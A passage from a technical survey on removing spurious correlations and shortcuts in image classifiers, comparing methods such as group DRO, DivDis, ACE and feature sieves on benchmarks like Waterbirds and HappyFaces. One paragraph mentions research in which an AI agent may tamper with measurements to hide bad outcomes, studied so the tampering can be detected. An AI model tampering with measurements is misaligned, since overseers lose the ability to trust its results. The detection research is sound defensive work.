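An engineer can also generate new pictures of waterbirds on land instead of giving extra weight to the existing 56. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use existing models to find the object in each picture and trace its outline. An image generator then repaints everything outside the outline, following prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They make four new versions of each training picture, all with the same bird, which comes to about 19,000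 images for Waterbirds.

The network first learns, without labels, to give similar internal features to two versions of the same bird and different features to different birds. The background changes between versions, so it does not help with this task. The classifier is then trained with equal group weights for the first two passes through the data and with group DRO after that.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%. It was 89.6% when the new pictures were used only as additional training data, without matching the versions, so both the pictures and the way of using them seem to matter. Leaving out the passes at equal weights lowered worst-group accuracy by about 4.8 points.

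Waterbirds is a favourable test for the method because its creators also made it by placing birds on new backgrounds. On MetaShift, a more realistic dataset of cat and dog photographs, the method reached 81.7%, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative in the comparison and 72.8% for last-layer retraining. The method needs group labels. It also breaks only links between a class and features outside the object's outline, so repainting the background would not help with a chest drain that lies across the lung.

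### How the methods compare

The first seven rows of this table come from the comparison by Garg and colleagues, which takes many of its figures from earlier papers. The last two come from the papers that introduced the methods. All figures are worst-group accuracies. The coloured-digit results use the five-class version with 0.5% counterexamples.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
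|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | – |
| Clustered features | none | 76.2% | 53.7% | 76.4% |
| Clustered heat maps (ExMap) | none | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| Easy and hard branches | none | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
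| Two difficulty scores | none | 91.9% | – | 83.4% |
| Generated backgrounds | training and validation | 92.5% | – | – |

ExMap clusters attribution maps instead of features. Its results and those of the 2026 methods suggest that group labels now help much less on these benchmarks than they did when the alternatives were Just Train Twice or clustering features.

Accuracy differences of one or two percentage points on Waterbirds mean little because some of the labels are wrong. About one in twelve images labelled as waterbirds shows a landbird. If the test images have the same error rate, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 92% on that class. A classifier could score higher only by learning the labelling mistakes.

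Baseline scores vary more between papers than the best methods' scores do. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 63.3% in this table, 70.8% in Yadav and colleagues' comparison and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues', while Fazla and Hashemi's version with balanced classes reaches 81.2%. On the coloured digits, Fazla and Hashemi list group DRO at 58.7%, 20 points below the figure in the table, although both give 76.4% for clustered features. A large improvement over a baseline may therefore depend more on how the baseline was tuned than on the new method.

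On skin images with naturally occurring patches, Garg and colleagues found almost no difference between training methods. For images without patches, the AUC was 0.922 with ordinary training, 0.923 with group DRO and 0.924 with their own method. Ordinary training already did fairly well on these images, so a method against shortcuts had little to correct.

### When there is more than one shortcut

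Each of these benchmarks has one main shortcut. UrbanCars has two, because both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that suppressing one shortcut increased reliance on the other.

The group sizes help explain this. For each type of car, *GRIT* (2025) gives 3,610 training images in which the background and the object both match the car, 190 in which only the background is wrong, 190 in which only the object is wrong and 10 in which both are wrong. Suppose an engineer knows only about the background and counts every image with the wrong background 19 times. The four groups then count as 3,610, 3,610, 190 and 190. The background no longer predicts the type of car, but the object still matches it 95% of the time. For a network that had relied mostly on the background, using the object now reduces the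 training loss more than it did before.

Balancing all eight groups would remove both links, but subsampling would leave only 10 images per group, or 80 of the original 8,000. The methods that do best on UrbanCars use more of the data. Most of these figures appear in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024):

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
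| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 95.9% | 55.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% |
| Concept discovery (CoBalT) | 96.3% | 80.0% |

Just Train Twice does much worse here than on Waterbirds. If the first network relies on both cues, it may still classify an image correctly when only one cue is misleading, so that image gets no extra weight when the second network is trained. The last row comes from *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), whose method searches for recurring concepts in the images without labels for them, so it can detect several cues at once.

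Shortcuts can also compete while a network is learning. *MiMu* (2025) added watermarks to images whose backgrounds were already a strong shortcut. Networks trained on these images relied less on the background, and their accuracy was usually between the accuracies of networks trained with only one of the two shortcuts. Because the watermark was the weaker shortcut, accuracy was higher overall than with the background alone.

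An engineer who knows both cues still has to decide how much effort to spend on each. *GRIT* uses pairs of images that differ only in the background or only in the second object. With equal numbers of each kind, replacing the second object accounted for only about 21% of the change in CLIP's internal features, because replacing a small object alters an image less than replacing the whole background. Equalizing the two shares would therefore take more pairs that vary the object.

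## Removing a shortcut when no counterexample exists

The methods in the previous section give counterexamples more influence, so they help little with the original cat and dog table, which has none. To remove a shortcut from such data, an engineer has to add something that the labelled pictures do not contain. This can be unlabelled pictures together with a person's answer, outside knowledge about the task, or an assumption about which cues to trust.

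### One set of labels for two tasks

In a version of Waterbirds where every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, one engineer might want to sort the photographs by bird and another by background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two engineers would label each photograph identically. A training procedure that receives only the labelled photographs has the same input in both cases, so it will classify a waterbird in a forest the same way for both engineers, which will be wrong for one of them.

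Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, express this with a set of near-optimal classifiers. It contains every classifier $f$ whose expected loss $L$ on data from the training source is at most a small number $\varepsilon$:

$$F^{\varepsilon} = \{ f : L(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Any two classifiers in this set give nearly the same answers on pictures from that source, so more such pictures cannot distinguish the one the engineer wanted from the others. Ordinary training still returns one of them, usually one that relies on the easier cue (simplicity bias).

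### HappyFaces

HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, requires an algorithm to produce both candidate classifiers, one for facial expressions and one for written words. In its labelled photographs, smiling faces have the word HAPPY written across them and unsmiling faces have the word SAD, so the label could refer to the expression or to the word. The algorithm also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which show a smiling face with SAD or an unsmiling one with HAPPY. A person can then rule out one of the classifiers by giving the correct label for a smiling face marked SAD.

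The benchmark's score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers, with all four combinations of word and expression counting equally. The baseline is 0.75, not 0.5. Suppose that both classifiers simply read the word. They are right whenever word and expression match, which is half the test. On the other half, the correct answers for word and expression are opposites, so two classifiers that agree are right once and wrong once. The score is

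$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75,$$

although the algorithm has not separated the two cues at all. Guessing at random on the conflicting photographs gives the same score on average.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled photographs in which word and expression conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, 100 of every 1,000 unlabelled photographs can help to separate the cues, but the algorithm's input does not identify which ones.

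### Training classifiers to disagree

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each a classifier. Every head learns to fit the labelled pictures. An additional loss pushes the heads towards different answers on the unlabelled pictures.

The obvious choice would be to reward disagreement itself, but Lee and colleagues argue that this can fail. A head that always gives the opposite answer to another disagrees with it completely, yet uses the same cue. They therefore make the heads' answers statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer says nothing about the other's. The loss measures the mutual information between the answers $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$, which is zero when they are independent:

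$$I(\hat{y}_1; \hat{y}_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled pictures for which one head predicts $a$ and the other predicts $b$. Another term keeps each head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

This loss explains why DivDis works best at a mix rate of 50%. Suppose that smiles and the word HAPPY each appear in half of the unlabelled photographs, and that two heads have perfectly learned expression and word. They then disagree on exactly the conflicting photographs, which gives these values:

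| Mix rate | Mutual information of the two correct classifiers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

At a mix rate of 50%, where word and expression conflict in half the photographs, the correct pair of heads has the lowest possible loss. At 10%, the correct pair has a higher loss, because independent heads would disagree on 500 of 1,000 photographs and only 100 contain a conflict. The heads can lower this loss by disagreeing on photographs where word and expression match, but one head must then be wrong on those photographs. Aligned AI's own method for HappyFaces, a variant of which it tuned for low mix rates, scored about 0.92 at a mix rate of 10%.

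To choose a head, DivDis picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, and a person labels them. The default is 16 labels, but one was enough in a test on digits joined to photographs. A person can also choose by comparing the heads' heat maps on a training picture, if the maps clearly show that one head uses the digit and the other uses the photograph.

On Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two networks trained separately in the usual way reached 34.8%, and choosing the better one with human labels raised this only to 36.0%. Human labels therefore help little unless training has already produced a classifier that uses the bird. DivDis also did better with four labelled pictures than last-layer retraining did with 128.

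This test was favourable, however, because the unlabelled pictures came from the balanced validation set of the original Waterbirds, which made the mix rate 50%, the value assumed in the loss.

### Tanks on sunny days

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated the idea for Aligned AI using a well-known but apocryphal story about a military tank detector that learned to recognise sunny days. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days, then trained a version of CLIP on them. The model separated the training pictures perfectly. On unlabelled pictures with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, it classified many forests without tanks as having tanks.

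Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. They compared the two classifiers on the unlabelled pictures where they disagreed most. Two pictures were enough to tell which classifier evidently detected tanks. Only the original classifier called the first picture a tank, and only the new one, evidently the tank detector, called the second a tank. Leask and colleagues gave no accuracy figures and did not describe the algorithm in detail, so the demonstration illustrates the procedure but does not show how reliable it is.

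Readers of the HappyFaces announcement asked what would stop a contestant from using prior knowledge. For example, a contestant who knows where the word appears could crop the photographs and train one classifier on the face and another on the text. Another reader agreed that this would be cheating in a benchmark of general ability, but argued that customers should want a safety product to contain such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that it intended the benchmark as a toy model for monitoring systems already in use. In that setting, engineers who know the subject would have built the original classifier, and the algorithm would alert them to an unexpected ambiguity.

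The same reader suggested using a clustering algorithm to sort the unlabelled photographs into four groups, one for each combination of word and expression. The labelled photographs would supply the labels for two of the groups. The other two, in which the word and expression conflict, must have opposite labels, and each of the two ways to assign them corresponds to one of the two classifiers. This makes the hidden assumption easier to see, because the photographs could also cluster by age, lighting or background colour.

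### When disagreement is not enough

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested DivDis and D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT first trains an ordinary classifier, then a second one that disagrees with it on as many unlabelled pictures as possible. It therefore works best when the cues conflict in every unlabelled picture, a mix rate of 100%. On images that each joined a digit to a photograph, both methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy as the mix rate moved away from the value at which each worked best.

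Accuracy also depended on the choice of network. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered it by 10 to 20 points on Waterbirds without counterexamples and on a collection of household objects. Training more classifiers did not recover the loss. With the second-best network for DivDis, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% with two classifier heads and 48.4% with five.

Benoit and colleagues also proved that disagreement alone guarantees very little. A small example shows why. Suppose that there are four unlabelled pictures and three classifiers:

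| Classifier | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right |

With two possible labels, any two of these classifiers disagree on exactly half of the pictures, as DivDis requires. But each is right only half the time, so a person has no good classifier to choose. In general, for $n$ pictures, there can be $2n - 1$ such classifiers, none better than chance. A flexible network could represent any of them. If DivDis finds a useful classifier, it is because the network already tends to learn features such as shapes and backgrounds rather than arbitrary lists of pictures.

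The best network also depends on the unlabelled data, so one that works well with one set may do poorly with another. In an experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data fixed and used two sets of unlabelled pictures. With the first set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and an 18-layer residual network 56.7%. With the second, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the residual network rose to 77.0%.

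*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) reduces the dependence on the mix rate by training the heads to disagree on only some of the pictures. The engineer chooses a minimum mix rate. If it is 10%, then in a batch of 100 unlabelled photographs, the method uses the heads' current predictions to pick the five most likely to show a smile with SAD and the five most likely to show an unsmiling face with HAPPY. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only these ten. The correct pair of classifiers then has the lowest possible loss as long as the true mix rate is at least the chosen minimum.

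Across six image and text datasets with a perfect shortcut, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than the other methods when the true mix rate was 10%, but became less accurate as the mix rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. The engineer therefore still needs a rough idea of the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data, but they set the threshold for "noticeably" knowing the true mix rates and test results. They also acknowledge that heads may disagree based on irrelevant features.

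ACE was applied to a problem in which a model learns from measurements of an AI agent's behaviour. In trusted data, the measurements always match the real outcome, but elsewhere the agent may tamper with them to hide a bad result. "The outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" therefore both fit the trusted labels. Tampering only makes bad outcomes look good, so the head to keep is the one that predicts "bad" when the two disagree, and no person has to choose between them. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, but an existing method that looks for evidence of tampering was the most accurate.

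### Saying what kind of thing to classify

An engineer who knows that the labels refer to birds can give the network this information. The method of Liu and colleagues needs only the name of the superclass. It uses CLIP to find the parts of a picture that match "a bird", then trains a network to separate the internal features that respond to those parts from the features that respond to the rest. Only the bird features contribute to the final answer. CLIP may itself associate waterbirds with water, but the method prompts it only with the word "bird", which fits every training picture and so cannot reveal the label.

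These are the worst-group accuracies with a few counterexamples in the training set (95% matching backgrounds) and with none:

| Method | Some counterexamples | None |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Superclass guidance | 84.4% | 79.7% |

Methods that balance groups perform best when the training data contain counterexamples. Without them, these methods lose much of their advantage, while the superclass method loses less than five points. An ordinary network trained and tested on pictures without backgrounds reached 83.0% in the right-hand column, so outside knowledge removed most of the loss in performance that the backgrounds had caused.

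Guidance of this kind cannot choose between two cues that both belong to the bird, such as its bill and the colour of its feathers. Liu and colleagues recommend using both in that case, and support this with a theorem about a linear model. If only one of two features determines the label and nobody knows which, using both gives the smallest worst-case error, provided that the features have a strong enough effect. That error is proportional to

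$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features during training. This factor is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, 50 at 0.99, and infinite at 1. At that point the two features are indistinguishable again, and the superclass no longer helps.

The superclass also has to be specific enough. On pictures of dog breeds, replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average.

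### Guidance from a language model

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adds knowledge from a language model to an image network in two ways. Explicit guidance trains the network to give two pictures similar internal features if the descriptions of their classes have similar meanings. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a fixed block taken from a language model before the last layer classifies them.

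| | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA with a strong link between hair and gender, overall | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds, overall | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The improvement on CelebA is substantial, but on Waterbirds the networks still misclassified about four out of five waterbirds on land. Gowda and colleagues describe the CelebA training set as heavily skewed but also call the rare groups unseen, so it is unclear whether the set contained any counterexamples.

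With two classes, explicit guidance adds very little information. All waterbird pictures share one description and all landbird pictures share another, so comparing the descriptions gives only one number, the similarity of "waterbird" and "landbird". If the background always matches the bird in training, a network can satisfy the guidance perfectly with features that represent only the background. With many classes, the descriptions would contain more information about how the classes relate.

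Part of the gain from implicit guidance may come from the optimizer. Gowda and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, to train the networks with implicit guidance, and stochastic gradient descent to train the others. In the experiment with coloured patches on digits, Adam alone reduced reliance on the shortcut.

### Marking the relevant part of the image

A person can also outline the object in each training picture. Explanation-guided learning uses these outlines to train the network so that its attribution map highlights the object, in the hope that the network will then use the object to classify the picture. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether the network does use the object.

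They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. Because they built the images themselves, they had more accurate outlines of the clothing than people would draw. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, so counterexamples were always present and the task was easier than one without any.

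Two of the training methods act on the attribution map, either by penalising highlights outside the object's outline or by matching the map to the outline. They increased the share of the map on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. This made the explanations look much better, but the networks' behaviour changed little, with accuracy on images with random shortcuts rising by at most 1.6 points on average.

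A simpler use of the outlines worked better. Adding images that showed only the object to the training data raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Tests with only the object or only the shortcut visible showed that the network relied more on the object after this training, at least for the square and for strongly linked backgrounds. The gain was smaller for the tint, because cutting out a tinted shirt leaves the tint on the shirt.

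Even these gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, which an engineer without counterexamples would not have.

In some cases, guidance made the maps less accurate as explanations. Before guidance, a map might highlight the coloured square because the network was using it. With a combination of methods and a 95% link, the maps moved to the object and the network relied on it more. But hiding the highlighted pixels no longer affected the network's answers as strongly as one would expect from the maps. A reviewer who saw only the maps would have overestimated the improvement.

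### Distrusting easy cues

Some methods need no outside information about the particular task, but assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended concept. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that a very small network should not be able to solve a hard recognition problem, so if it does almost as well as a large one, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

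On digits whose colour indicated their class, a small network reached 97.0% accuracy and a large one 99.9%. On digits without colour, they reached 90.8% and 99.6%. The smaller gap between the networks on coloured digits is a useful warning of a shortcut, but some real tasks are easy too, since the small network reached 90.8% without colour.

Dagaev and colleagues also used the small network to reweight the training images. If it gives the correct label $y_i$ of image $x_i$ a probability of $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, the image's weight in training the large network is

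$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

An image that the small network classifies with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02, and one classified with 40% confidence gets 0.6. In tests on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, this weighting made the large network much more accurate on images with a misleading shortcut.

In those tests, however, only 30% of the training images had the shortcut, so the network could learn the object from the other 70%. If every image had the shortcut, the small network would be confident about all of them, and their weights would be equally small. Because the method divides each weight by the batch total, the images would end up with equal weights, and training would proceed almost as if they were unweighted. The small network can still help detect a shortcut in such a dataset, but the reweighting can hardly remove it.

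The reweighting also helped less with pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. The small network had probably learned some real features of these objects, so the reweighting gave useful images too little weight. Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure guaranteed to find the right size for the small network.

The feature sieve, which Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, introduced, suppresses easy features inside the network and not easy images, so it can act even when every image has the shortcut. It attaches a small auxiliary network to one of the middle layers and alternates between two steps:

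1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the features available at that layer, without changing them.
2. The auxiliary network stays fixed, and the layers below it change until its prediction gives every class the same probability.

This removes the features that made the label easy to predict from the early layers, so later layers have to learn others. Tiwari and Shenoy joined digits to photographs so that the digit and the photograph always matched the label. The sieve made the digit harder to read from the network's later layers and the photograph easier to read.

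They also tested it on photographs of human activities. The background always matches the activity in the training photographs, such as rock for climbing, but differs in the test photographs, such as ice for climbing. The method's accuracy was 3.2% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method's. On natural photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers get wrong, the relative gain was about 11%.

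Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the simple feature may be the best one. If the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones, colour is the intended concept, and a sieve that removes it leaves the network with worse cues. They therefore use accuracy on validation data to decide where to attach the auxiliary network and how strongly to suppress features. This helps preserve a useful simple feature, but it also preserves a shortcut that works perfectly in both the training and validation data. In one version of the activity test, they took the validation images from the test set, where the backgrounds differ, and so added information that the training data lack.

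### Modelling whole images

A generative classifier applies Bayes' rule to its estimates of how likely an image $x$ would be in each class:

$$\frac{p(\text{cat} \mid x)}{p(\text{dog} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat})}{p(x \mid \text{dog})} \times \frac{p(\text{cat})}{p(\text{dog})}.$$

A generative model avoids gradient starvation because its loss depends on how well it predicts the whole image, including the cat. After it learns the background, it can still reduce its loss by learning the cat.

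The classifier still learns the background, so the two cues conflict when a cat is on a lawn. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and shape and background are independent within each class. If the animal's shape is 1,000 times as likely for a cat and the lawn is 100 times as likely for a dog, the classifier favours "cat" by 10 to 1. If the lawn is 100,000 times as likely for a dog, it favours "dog" by 100 to 1. The training set has no cats on lawns, so nothing in it keeps the lawn's ratio from becoming enormous.

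The method therefore assumes that the core feature provides more evidence than the shortcut, which is more plausible when the shortcut is a small mark than when it is a background that fills most of the image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* found an advantage on the new subclasses in BREEDS, but that does not show which cue the classifier would use when a shortcut matches every label.

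### Practice on other shortcuts

A model that sees counterexamples to some shortcuts might also learn that context can mislead, and so rely less on a shortcut for which it has no counterexample. Yang and colleagues tested this with SpuriVerse, their benchmark of 124 misleading cues, by fine-tuning vision-language models on generated pictures of some cues and testing them on others. Accuracy rose to about 78%, which suggests the models had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore.

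However, the cue in every training picture is meant to point to a wrong answer, so a model could also improve by learning to reject whatever answer the surroundings suggest. That rule would also work on the unseen cues in SpuriVerse, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, in which a person holding an umbrella usually is standing in the rain. Adding pictures whose surroundings point to the right answer would make the rule less useful during training.
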